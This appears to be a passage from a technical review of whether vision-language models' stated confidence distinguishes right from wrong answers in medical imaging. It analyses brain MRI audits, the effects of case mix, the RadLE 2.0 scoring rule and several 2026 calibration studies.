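To find out where a correlation between confidence and correctness comes from, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the underlying covariance into two parts. The answer term measures whether the answer that the model states more confidently is also the answer that is right more often. The within-answer terms measure whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones among the "yes" answers alone, and among the "no" answers alone. In symbols:

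$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,z)=\underbrace{q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mathrm{PPV}-\mathrm{NPV})}_{\text{answer term}}+\underbrace{q\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z\mid \text{yes})+(1-q)\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,z\mid \text{no})}_{\text{within-answer terms}}$$

Here $c$ is stated confidence, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of "yes" answers is $q$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean confidences on "yes" and "no" answers. PPV and NPV, the positive and negative predictive values, are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The equation is an identity (the law of total covariance), so it holds for any confidence signal and any yes/no question.

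For example, Gemma-4-12B's mean stated confidence is 0.969 on correct "yes" answers, 0.970 on incorrect "yes" answers, and 0.905 on "no" answers, whether correct or incorrect. Its confidence therefore differs by about 0.065 between "yes" and "no", with almost no difference between correct and incorrect uses of the same answer.

On patients, it says "yes" to 51.9% of slices. Those answers are right 82.6% of the time, and its "no" answers are right 44.3% of the time. The answer term is

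$$0.519\times0.481\times0.065\times(0.826-0.443)\approx+0.006.$$

On healthy volunteers, it says "yes" to 47.5% of slices. All of those answers are wrong and all its "no" answers are right, which gives

$$0.475\times0.525\times0.065\times(0-1)\approx-0.016.$$

The sign changes even though the model's tendency to state more confidence with "yes" is the same in both calculations. Both figures are approximate because the mean confidences combine slices from the two populations.

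For volunteers, every "yes" answer is wrong and every "no" answer is right, so the within-answer terms are exactly zero for any model and any confidence signal. The sign of the correlation there only shows which answer the model states more confidently. For Gemma-4-12B, the correlation is −0.821; it would be −1 if the answer alone determined the model's confidence. The square of the correlation, about two-thirds, is the share of the variation in confidence associated with the choice of answer.

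The correlation has opposite signs on patients and volunteers for all eight models, but for MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B the values are near zero, so the change of sign could easily be noise. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues had confidence broken down by outcome for only four models. An approximate decomposition fits three of them, while in InternVL2.5-8B a small within-answer signal has the opposite effect. They call this part of the study exploratory.

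The reversal is not limited to VLMs or to confidence that a model states as a number. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied non-VLM classifiers, using their internal scores as the measure of confidence. They trained the classifiers on five datasets, each with a misleading cue. In one dataset, of photographs of people, the task was to recognise hair colour and the misleading cue was gender. Accepting only the more confident answers raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but in the photographs it lowered accuracy for the group the classifier handled worst. Each group combined one true label with one value of the cue, so every image in a group had the same right answer. The sign of the correlation between confidence and correctness within a group therefore depends on which answer the classifier favours, as it does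 with the volunteers.

The direction of the answer term is harder to predict in a new domain. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) describes a bias towards "yes" across many kinds of yes/no task. But a model that often answers "yes" does not necessarily state more confidence when it does, and the brain MRI models differ in both respects. Gemma-3-4B answers "yes" for nearly three-quarters of the healthy slices but appears to state more confidence with "no". Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly ever answers "yes" for a patient slice but appears to state more confidence when it does.

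### Comparing the gate with a rule that ignores confidence

If a model's stated confidence mostly depends on which answer it gives, a user could ignore the confidence and accept, say, every "yes". Sabbaghziarani and colleagues compared their gate with the best of three such rules for each model: accept every "yes", every "no" or every answer. The table gives the share of patient slices each method could accept with at most 20% errors. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal patient slices that a model calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal patient slices that it calls normal.

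| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accepted by confidence gate | Accepted by answer-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.423 | 0.615 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.198 | 0.872 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.042 | 0.984 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.619 | 0.473 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.424 | 0.814 | 0 | 35.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.616 | 0.702 | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.637 | 0.573 | 2.5% | 0 |
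| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.690 | 0.601 | 57.8% | 0 |

Filtering MedGemma-4B's answers by stated confidence can do harm. Its "yes" answers are reliable enough to accept at the 20% limit, but it appears to state "no" more confidently, and only 38% of its "no" answers are right. Accepting the most confident answers first therefore tends to let in the wrong ones, and no confidence threshold meets the limit. A user who ignored the stated confidence and accepted every "yes" could keep over a third of the slices.

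Qwen3.6-27B seems to show the opposite, but much of the contrast comes from where the limit falls. Its "yes" answers are wrong 20.2% of the time, slightly over the limit, so the answer-only rule scores zero. The gate only has to remove a few wrong answers to get under the limit.

Gemma-4-12B at the 10% limit gives the clearest sign that confidence carries information beyond the answer. About 17% of its "yes" answers and 56% of its "no" answers are wrong, so no rule based on the answer alone meets the limit. The gate still found 24.4% of slices, roughly 290, with an error rate of at most 10%. Mean confidence is almost identical on correct and incorrect "yes" answers, but the two groups can still differ at the top of the range. This result counts against the claim that stated confidence holds no useful information, although the researchers picked the threshold after seeing the outcomes and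 did not test it on new slices.

### Changing the case mix

Patients and volunteers differ in more than how many of them have tumours. The patient images come with the skull digitally removed, for example, while the volunteer images keep it. To isolate the case mix, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues kept to the patient slices and reweighted them, as if positive slices were rarer or more common, while holding each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed. Bayes' rule then gives the share of "yes" answers that are wrong:

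$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}{(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)+\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the case mix. At the study's own mix of 70%, Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers are 17% wrong. If one slice in ten were positive, the calculation would be

$$\frac{0.298\times0.9}{0.298\times0.9+0.616\times0.1}=\frac{0.268}{0.330}\approx0.81.$$

So 81% of the same model's most confident answers would be wrong, with no change in its ability to recognise a tumour.

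The next table extends this to rarer targets with a hypothetical calculation for a simplified model. The model has Gemma-4-12B's sensitivity and specificity, and its stated confidence is 0.97 for every "yes" and 0.905 for every "no", with no other information about its errors. ECE uses ten equal bins, as in the August audit.

| Share of positive images | "Yes" answers wrong | "No" answers wrong | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
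|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 56% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 33% | 35% | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 81% | 6% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.001 |

AUROC falls from a respectable 0.71 to almost zero, so nearly every wrong answer ends up with higher confidence than nearly every right one. ECE improves slightly over the same range, so someone tracking only ECE would conclude that the model had become a little more trustworthy. If the model were instead more confident when it answered "no", AUROC would rise from 0.29 in the top row to nearly 1 in the bottom row.

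This complicates the test suggested earlier for the general view, which was to look for a domain where a VLM has middling accuracy but informative confidence. In the top row, the simplified model partly passes that test, with an accuracy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.71, even though it gives every "yes" one confidence and every "no" another. Computing AUROC separately for the "yes" and "no" answers would reveal this, because both values would be 0.5.

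The bottom row corresponds to a screening task with one target per thousand images. Suppose the simplified model sees 100,000 images, 100 of which contain the target. It says "yes" to 62 of those 100 and to about 29,770 others. A gate set at 0.95 accepts exactly these "yes" answers, and 99.8% of them are wrong. The model's "no" answers contain only 38 errors among about 70,170 images, mostly because the target is rare. Calling the same number of randomly chosen images clear would miss only about 70 targets.

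Such case mixes are normal in screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in the German breast screening programme, of whom 6.2 per thousand were diagnosed with cancer. Each woman has four images, two of each breast, so if a cancer shows on one or two of them, roughly 1.6 to 3.1 images per thousand are positive. A purpose-built AI system in the study gave a useful signal at this case mix. It tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, and 45 of those women had a confirmed cancer, compared with about 1,630 expected in a random selection of the same size. The tagged group thus had fewer cancers by a factor of 36, whereas the images that get a "no" from the simplified model still contain more than half as many targets as a random selection would. The 45 exclude any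 cancers that the radiologists also missed, and the system used a trained classifier's score instead of a stated confidence.

Tumour prevalence in brain MRI has a similar range. *Prevalence of incidental intracranial findings on magnetic resonance imaging* (Sunny, Amoo and colleagues, 2022) combined 34 studies, mostly of people with no neurological complaint, and estimated that 11.9 scans per thousand show an unexpected tumour. The estimate rises from 0.2 per thousand at age one to 34 at age 80. The share of positive slices would be lower still, because many slices in a scan with a tumour will not show it. A hospital that moved a gate from a brain tumour clinic to routine scans would be moving from near the top of the table to near the bottom.

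Researchers already study such shifts in medical image classifiers. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) reports that, across 30 medical classification tasks, ignoring a change in prevalence can seriously damage calibration, decision thresholds and performance estimates. It proposes estimating the prevalence at the new site and adjusting the classifier to it. A rough equivalent for a VLM would be to discard its stated confidence and attach to each "yes" or "no" the error rate that Bayes' rule gives for the local prevalence. This requires the model's measured sensitivity and specificity to hold at the new site, which is a strong assumption. Gemma-4-12B's specificity was 0.702 on the patients' normal slices but 0.525 on healthy volunteers, while InternVL2.5-8B's rose from 0.615 to 0.957.

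Reweighting the case mix was enough to reverse the relationship between confidence and correctness within a single source of images. But this does not show that case mix accounts for the whole difference between patients and volunteers, since the models also gave different answers to normal slices from the two groups.

### Harder and easier tasks

The task itself can change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even when the case mix stays the same, as the lesion-side question in the August audit suggested. To allow for this, psychologists first measure the ability to distinguish two categories as

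$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of positive items the person calls positive, $F$ is the share of negative items the person calls positive, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. They then calculate meta-$d'$, the value of $d'$ that an ideal rater would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ measures how much of the information available for the answer also reaches the rating. An ideal rater has a ratio of 1.

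*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to three language models on three text tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it is missing a "the". The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, AUROC differed significantly between tasks and closely followed $d'$, while the ratio did not differ significantly. So their confidence looked better on some tasks mainly because they were better at those tasks. The third model, Mistral-Medium-2508, was an exception because its ratio varied by up to 0.20 between tasks. In one comparison between different models on different tasks, AUROC and the ratio ranked the two cases in opposite orders.

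These results are about text, but they suggest why brain MRI may be an especially unfavourable place to look for informative confidence. On the sentiment task, $d'$ was above 3, whereas Gemma-4-12B's sensitivity and specificity on glioma patients give a $d'$ of about 0.8. A low AUROC on a task the model performs this poorly is weak evidence of how informative its confidence would be on street signs or printed text, where its $d'$ may be much higher. The text results also count against the strongest form of the general view. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the stated confidence of the models tested reflected a good part of the information they had.

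Pooling several tasks causes the same problem as pooling two populations, because the law of total covariance applies in both cases. If a model states higher confidence on easy tasks than on hard ones, the pooled correlation will be positive even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within any one task. If it states higher confidence on the hard tasks, the pooled correlation can be negative.

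The same model can therefore show opposite confidence-correctness gaps in two domains, even if it is equally good at detecting its own errors in both. Gemma-4-12B's correlation over patients and volunteers together is −0.461, which describes neither group and would have been different if the study had included fewer volunteers. A pooled score from ten visual domains would likewise depend partly on how many positive images each domain contributed, so it could not show on its own that the gap generalises.

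### How firm the result on patients is

The most serious objection to the failure at the 5% limit is that the labels may be unreliable. As in the August audit, no radiologist checked that the outlined tissue is visible in the slice the model saw. The outlines also include the cavity left by surgery and changes from radiation, so a slice labelled positive may not contain a tumour. Conversely, a treated patient's slice may show changes that nobody outlined. If more than one in twenty of the accepted slices had disputable labels, even an excellent reader could fail a 5% limit.

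Wrong labels are less of a concern for the volunteers. No expert read each of their slices, but at the rate Sunny and colleagues report, about one of the 100 volunteers would have an unexpected tumour. Even if it appeared in all of that person's roughly 27 slices, at most about 1% of the slices would be mislabelled, which is far too few to explain Gemma-4-12B's 47.5% false-alarm rate.

For the patients, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reply with a check on clearer cases. They kept 480 positive slices with at least 400 pixels (4 square centimetres) of marked tissue, on sequences where it should be easier to see, and 140 negative slices with no marked tissue within 10 millimetres. They then reweighted these slices to the original case mix and reran the threshold search for four models, including Gemma-4-12B and both reasoning models. Again, no threshold met the 5% limit. The models were too far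 off for a slightly better confidence signal to make up the difference. For all of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers together to meet the limit on these slices, its specificity would have to be

$$1-\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.70}{0.30}\times0.68\approx0.92,$$

and it was 0.70.

The check leaves some doubt because it selects easier images without having a radiologist reread them. It also shows how much coverage at the looser limits depends on the choice of slices. At the 20% limit, GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage rose from 2.5% of slices to 56% because its "yes" answers were now just above the limit instead of well above it. The study gives no confidence intervals for these coverage figures or for the decomposition, so small differences between models mean little.

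Written-out reasoning did not solve the problem either. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest accuracy on patients, 0.663, but neither it nor GLM-4.6V-Flash could keep any slices at the 5% limit. The study tested eight open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the most capable closed models would do better on the same slices.

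## The case that better models narrow the gap

Neither brain MRI audit tested a closed frontier model, meaning a top-performing system that users can reach only through its developer's service. The August 2026 audit refers to frontier multimodal systems, but the largest model in either audit, Qwen3.6-27B, is free to download and small enough to run on a single workstation. The gap could therefore be a weakness of small open-weight models that larger models have to a lesser degree.

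The follow-up audit offers slight evidence that better models may narrow the gap. At the 20% error limit, the confidence gate kept about half of the patient slices for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-12B, the two most accurate models on those slices, and almost none for the other six.

### How higher accuracy could help

Better models should have more informative confidence. Suppose a model's evidence about a tumour is a single number, which tends to be high when there is a tumour and low when there isn't. The model answers "yes" above the midpoint and "no" below it, and its confidence is the distance from the midpoint. Errors occur when the evidence falls on the wrong side, usually only slightly. As the model gets better at detecting tumours, its right answers move away from the midpoint while its errors stay close to it, so confidence separates the two more cleanly.

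If the evidence follows normal curves whose centres are $d'$ apart, half the images are positive, and $m=d'/2$, the AUROC of this ideal confidence is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{\Phi(m)\,\Phi(-m)}\int_0^\infty \varphi(t+m)\,\Phi(m-t)\,dt$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, $\Phi$ is the area below a given point, and $t$ is the distance of a wrong answer from the midpoint.

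| $d'$ | Accuracy | AUROC of ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The top row roughly matches Gemma-4-12B's performance on glioma patients. At that level, even a model that used all its evidence when stating its confidence would reach an AUROC of only 0.63, apart from any help from the case mix. A model that saw tumours much better could reach 0.90 without getting better at turning evidence into confidence. GPT-5's results on text tasks, described in the previous section, fit this pattern.

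However, the stated confidence has to depend on the evidence. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 95 has an AUROC of 0.5 in every row.

### RadLE 2.0

RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam) is the most direct test of the view so far. The CRASH Lab, a medical AI evaluation group at Ashoka University in India, developed the test. The lab released a technical report and leaderboard in July 2026, according to *Suvrankar Datta*, the university's profile of the radiologist who leads the project. The lab tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. Both could rate their confidence in a diagnosis from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know".

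The Decoder reports three indices, each with a different leading model.

| Index | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted (the primary index) | Right and wrong answers, weighted by stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) |
| Accuracy | Share of diagnoses that are right | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) |
| Handover readiness | Reliability of the answers given, share of cases answered, and success in passing uncertain cases to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

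On the primary index, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points and Claude Fable 5 scored 758. The open-weight and medically trained models did much worse. They attempted nearly every case and were frequently wrong, often with medium to high confidence. This is consistent with the gap being largest in weaker models, and the brain MRI panels included only models from these two groups.

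But The Decoder also reports that several of the leading closed commercial models made so many highly confident misdiagnoses that their confidence was an unreliable guide to accuracy.

### What the score rewards

Datta explained the scoring rule in an interview with ReachMD, a broadcaster for doctors. The confidence rating is multiplied by +1 for a right answer and by −1 for a wrong one. If a diagnosis has probability $p$ of being right and the reader states confidence $k$, the expected score is

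$$kp-k(1-p)=k(2p-1).$$

This is zero at $p=0.5$, so every confidence rating above 0, including the top one, breaks even at an accuracy of 50%. In the scheme Kalai and colleagues propose, this corresponds to telling a model to answer only if it is more than 50% confident.

Because the formula is linear in $k$, the middle ratings are never the best choice. A reader who thinks a diagnosis is 60% likely to be correct can expect 0.8 points from a rating of 4 and 0.4 from a rating of 2. Below 50%, the best choice is "I don't know" or a rating of 0. The scoring rewards exaggeration above 50%, although The Decoder describes it as rewarding honesty. Under the Brier score, a reader does best by stating the probability they believe.

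A break-even point of 50% is also lenient for medicine. To discourage answers with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, the penalty for a wrong answer would have to be 19 times the reward for a right one. A model could therefore do well on RadLE 2.0 and still fail to meet the 5% limit, as every model did in the follow-up brain MRI audit.

The rule as Datta described it gives at most 800 points for 200 cases, so the published total of 2,000 must involve further scaling, such as multiplying every score by 2.5. The break-even point stays at 50% under any scaling, as long as a wrong answer loses exactly what a right one would have gained.

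The score combines accuracy, abstention and confidence, so very different models can reach the same total. The table shows four hypothetical models that would all score about 758, assuming the lab multiplies by 2.5. AUROC covers only the cases each model answers.

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong at top confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 4 and never abstains | 69% | 31% | 0% | 31% | 0.5 |
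| Always states 4 but abstains often | 50% | 12% | 38% | 12% | 0.5 |
| Answers everything, stating 4 when right and 1.5 on average when wrong | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0–17% | 0.81–1 |
| Always states 2 and never abstains | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

Only the third model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The first is accurate enough to benefit from constant overconfidence. If a hospital accepted every diagnosis rated 4, 31% of those from the first model would be wrong, compared with about 19% from the second. A score of 758 cannot distinguish between these models.

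Chance also affects the scores, because there are only 200 cases. If these were a random sample of hard radiology cases, the 95% margin of error would be about 256 points for the first model's score and 191 for the second's. The radiologists' lead over Claude Fable 5 is 231 points. The error in a comparison between readers is smaller than these margins suggest, because they all read the same cases and a hard case tends to be hard for everyone. Even so, small differences between the leading models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

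### How much comes from accuracy

Models' accuracy on difficult radiology cases has improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Board-certified radiologists named the right diagnosis 83% of the time, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro averaged 57% on the same cases over three runs through the developer interface and scored 51% in a single run through the web interface.

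These tests don't measure confidence, because the prompt told the models not to express uncertainty. But they show how much accuracy alone could change the newer score. A model that was right 30% of the time and always stated a confidence of 4 would score −800 on the 2,000-point scale. At 57% it would score +280. That 1,080-point gain is several times the difference between Claude Fable 5 and the radiologists, and it involves no change in how the model states its confidence.

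There is good reason to believe the gain in accuracy was real. Models can sometimes score well on a benchmark without seeing the images. In an extreme case from the Stanford work on "mirages", which Tangermann reports in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre When Asked to Diagnose*, a model took first place on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to any images. Hints in the questions could not have helped on the first RadLE, because every case came with the same prompt. RadLE's researchers also kept the cases private, and a reverse image search found no copies in public datasets. A model could still guess diagnoses that are common in exams, but this is unlikely to account for a rise from 30% to 57%.

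In RadLE 2.0, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 16 models, but Claude Fable 5 scored higher on the confidence-weighted index. Claude Fable 5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro must therefore come from its confidence ratings, its abstentions or both. The radiologists' lead seems to have a similar source, since according to The Decoder the strongest models nearly match them on accuracy.

This still doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5 is better at recognising its own errors. The rule rewards high ratings when accuracy is above 50%, so a model can raise its score just by giving higher ratings. If two models were both right 65% of the time and never abstained, the one that always stated 4 would score 600 and the one that always stated 2 would score 300, but neither model's ratings would indicate which diagnoses were wrong. An AUROC for each model, together with its accuracy and abstention rate,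 would show whether the best closed models separate right answers from wrong ones or only have a better overall level of confidence.

The choice of cases also limits the result. The first RadLE included only images with one clear diagnosis, chosen to separate experts from novices. If RadLE 2.0 follows the same design, it cannot measure how confident models are when they report disease in healthy people. Gemma-4-12B's most confident errors on brain MRI were of this kind.

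### How much comes from abstention

A model can reduce its confident errors by answering fewer questions. According to RadLE 2.0, several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Under its scoring rule, a model gains by abstaining on any group of questions that it can identify and gets right less than half the time. The group could be as broad as all CT scans.

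Developers seem to have considerable control over how often a model abstains. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved the rate of false statements in Muse Spark 1.1, and attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. xAI's Grok 4.5, by contrast, has more knowledge than its predecessor but makes considerably more false statements, because it is also more confident in its wrong answers. If greater capability alone made models better at recognizing what they don't know, the rate of false statements should have moved in the same direction for both.

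Older models also differed in how often they abstained. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 Vision refused a substantial share of questions about brain MRI while other models answered all of them. GPT-4 Vision was far less capable than the models in RadLE 2.0, so a model does not have to be very capable to abstain. A refusal also does not always indicate uncertainty about the image, since a developer may train a model to decline medical questions in general.

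The wording of the abstention option also matters. In tests of 17 language models on three medical benchmarks, adding "I don't know" to the possible answers made the models choose wrong answers more often. They were also less cautious when they could admit uncertainty than when they could reject the other options with "None of the above". The tests did not concern radiology images specifically, but they suggest that different wording in RadLE 2.0 could have changed the abstention rates and perhaps the ranking.

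For a hospital, abstention may be as useful as informative confidence. If a model reliably declines the cases it would get wrong, the hospital doesn't need a threshold on the model's stated confidence. The 0-to-4 rating is then useful only if it can separate right from wrong among the remaining answers. Muse Spark 1.1's lead on the handover index reflects how it answers and declines together, so it doesn't show how well the model's ratings would work for deciding which answers to accept.

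### Closed and open models on brain scans

NeuroVLM-Bench comes closer than RadLE to repeating the brain MRI audits with stronger models, because RadLE covers many parts of the body. NeuroVLM-Bench contains two-dimensional MRI and CT images of brain tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis, other abnormalities and normal brains. Models had to fill in a form with the diagnosis, its subtype, the type of scan, the MRI sequence and the plane. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues screened 20 closed, open-weight and medical models on 30% of the data, tested the best 11 on another 45%, and compared six finalists on images they had held back.

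The closed models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat were the best at diagnosis. MedGemma 1.5 4B was the best open-weight model, and with a few solved examples in its prompt, it came close to several closed models that were given none. It is about as small as the weakest models in the August audit, so the models do not divide simply into small open ones that fail and large closed ones that succeed. The comparison favours MedGemma, though, because only it had the help of examples.

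The benchmark measures confidence with ECE and the Brier score, and a closed model could lead on these metrics just by making fewer mistakes. This matters especially because of the form, on which the models identified the type of scan and the plane almost perfectly but often got the subtype wrong.

Models classified tumours more reliably than any other condition, but tumours also dominate parts of the data. In two of the source collections, 7,021 of 7,543 images show a tumour, so a model that habitually reported tumours with confidence would be right on nearly all of those images. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues also found that some models did well on particular conditions and poorly on others. Confidence results would have to be split by condition, and preferably by answer, to show that closed models have a smaller gap on brain scans.

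### More accurate models with more confident errors

The main evidence against this view comes from the August audit, where Gemma-4-12B was both the most accurate model and the most confident when wrong. Across the six models, the more accurate ones tended to have higher mean confidence on their wrong answers (rank correlation 0.71). With six models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance, and it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

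Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between developers. The audit includes two such pairs: Gemma-3-4B and the newer, larger Gemma-4-12B, and the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL.

ECE was 0.097 lower for the larger Gemma model than for the smaller one, and accuracy was 0.139 higher. If the models were overconfident throughout, as they appear to have been, mean stated confidence must have risen by about 0.04, so all of the improvement in ECE came from accuracy. The confidently-wrong rate fell from 46% to 33% for the same reason.

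With the larger Qwen model, by contrast, ECE fell by 0.089, nearly twice the gain in accuracy, so mean stated confidence fell by about 0.04. But the confidently-wrong rate stayed at 36%, because the larger model gave a confidence of at least 0.8 to a larger share of its errors.

Whether the gap narrowed from Gemma-3-4B to Gemma-4-12B depends on what the user needs. The newer model makes fewer confident mistakes, which helps a user who accepts every answer. But almost none of its remaining mistakes come with low confidence, so a user who relies on low confidence to catch them would miss nearly all of them.

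Text models showed the same separation in 2025, when researchers compared twelve of them on clinical questions. GPT-4o had a mean accuracy of 74% and a mean confidence of 63%, while the much weaker Qwen2-7B had an accuracy of 46% and a confidence of 76%. The better models' mean confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and GPT-4o was even underconfident on average. But the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers was only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points across the twelve models. GPT-4o had the largest difference, so discrimination may also have improved with capability, but far less than the match between mean confidence and accuracy did. These models are now old, and the questions did not test vision.

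### Models released after RadLE 2.0

The strongest models have changed since July 2026. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* includes several newer ones and measures a related skill, recognising which patients need urgent attention. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, compared with 42.7 for a policy that escalates every patient and names the right danger. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro is not statistically significant.

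The leaderboard's penalties imply a much lower threshold for acting than RadLE 2.0's. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a benign one. If $p$ is the probability that a case is serious and the model can name the right danger, escalating is the better choice when $7p>1-p$, or when $p$ is above one in eight. A model therefore has to act on a danger it rates as unlikely, whereas in RadLE 2.0 it gains by committing to a diagnosis it rates as more likely than not.

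A high score on such a test requires good decisions under uncertainty, but not accurate stated confidence. A model could escalate the right patients and still state a confidence of 95 for every diagnosis. The leaderboard scores are encouraging about the newest models' caution, but they do not measure whether a user could rely on the confidence these models state for an answer about an image.

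## Evidence from other medical images

The brain MRI audits covered one organ, one imaging method and a few questions with fixed answers. Four other studies from 2026 changed these conditions and also had VLMs state their confidence.

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, used the widest range of questions. They pooled three public radiology collections for visual question answering (VQA), with questions about the type of scan, the plane, the organ and any abnormality. Some questions are closed, with set answers such as yes and no. For open questions, the vision–language model writes its own answer, and a language model judges whether it is right.

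Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, used 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case offers five answers and includes ultrasound images, sometimes with CT, MRI or X-rays. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, asked six models to classify microscope images of stained breast tissue as malignant or benign. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, had three models look for fractures in children's wrist X-rays. Those three models date from 2024, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

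| Study | Images | Models | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues | Radiology images from three public collections | Eight open-weight models: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT, 2 to 38 billion parameters | Stated number, and agreement among 20 answers |
| Han and colleagues | 94 cases, usually with 3 or 4 images each | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o | Stated 0–100%, and agreement among 20 answers |
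| Güler and colleagues | 58 tissue images and 58 matching masks | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT 5.3, Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stated 0–100, in five separate runs |
| Haupt and colleagues | 2,298 X-rays from 1,000 children | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Stated 0–100 for each image |

### Overconfidence with other organs and scans

On the radiology questions, stated confidence was about as far off as it was on brain MRI. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Byun and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.243 on closed questions and 0.419 on open ones, compared with a range of 0.27 to 0.40 in the August 2026 audit. They suggest that a list of possible answers constrains a model in a way that free writing does not.

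The main comparison of all eight models uses agreement between repeated answers instead of stated confidence. Each model answers the same question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of those answers that have the same meaning. By this measure, every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points.

Larger models were no better calibrated on average. From one size to the next within a model family, calibration error fell in 8 of 15 comparisons and rose in 7. As Qwen3-VL grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and its mean agreement from 86% to 95%, so its overconfidence stayed at about 30 points. InternVL3 is a poor test of whether more accurate models are less overconfident, because its 38-billion-parameter version was less accurate than its 8-billion-parameter version (55% versus 62%).

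Changing the prompt did not solve the problem either. Byun and colleagues tried prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, warned of a penalty, or asked for confidence in words or in a separate step. Most of these variants did not improve the calibration of stated confidence, and several made it worse. The exception was a prompt that asked for several candidate answers with a probability for each, but on open questions it only reduced ECE from 0.419 to 0.356.

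In the breast tissue study, the six models had a mean stated confidence of 79.8 and an accuracy of 69.4% when shown the tissue image. Güler and colleagues then removed most of the visual information by replacing the image with a mask, a two-colour picture that marks the positions and shapes of some cell nuclei. The mask has no staining or texture and leaves out the glands. Accuracy fell to 49.6%, below the 55.2% a model would get by always answering "benign".

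Güler and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the models maintain confidence independent of accuracy. The models lowered their confidence when they had only the mask, but by too little. Mean confidence fell by 12 points, from 79.8 to 67.6, while accuracy fell by 20, so their overconfidence grew from 10 points to 18. Average confidence with the mask also varied considerably between models, from about 55, close to the 50 that would suit a guess between two answers, to about 81.

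In the wrist study, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images but classified only 55% of the children correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean confidence was about 79, and it was right for half of the children. The test set contained equal numbers of children with and without a fracture, so both models' accuracy was close to chance.

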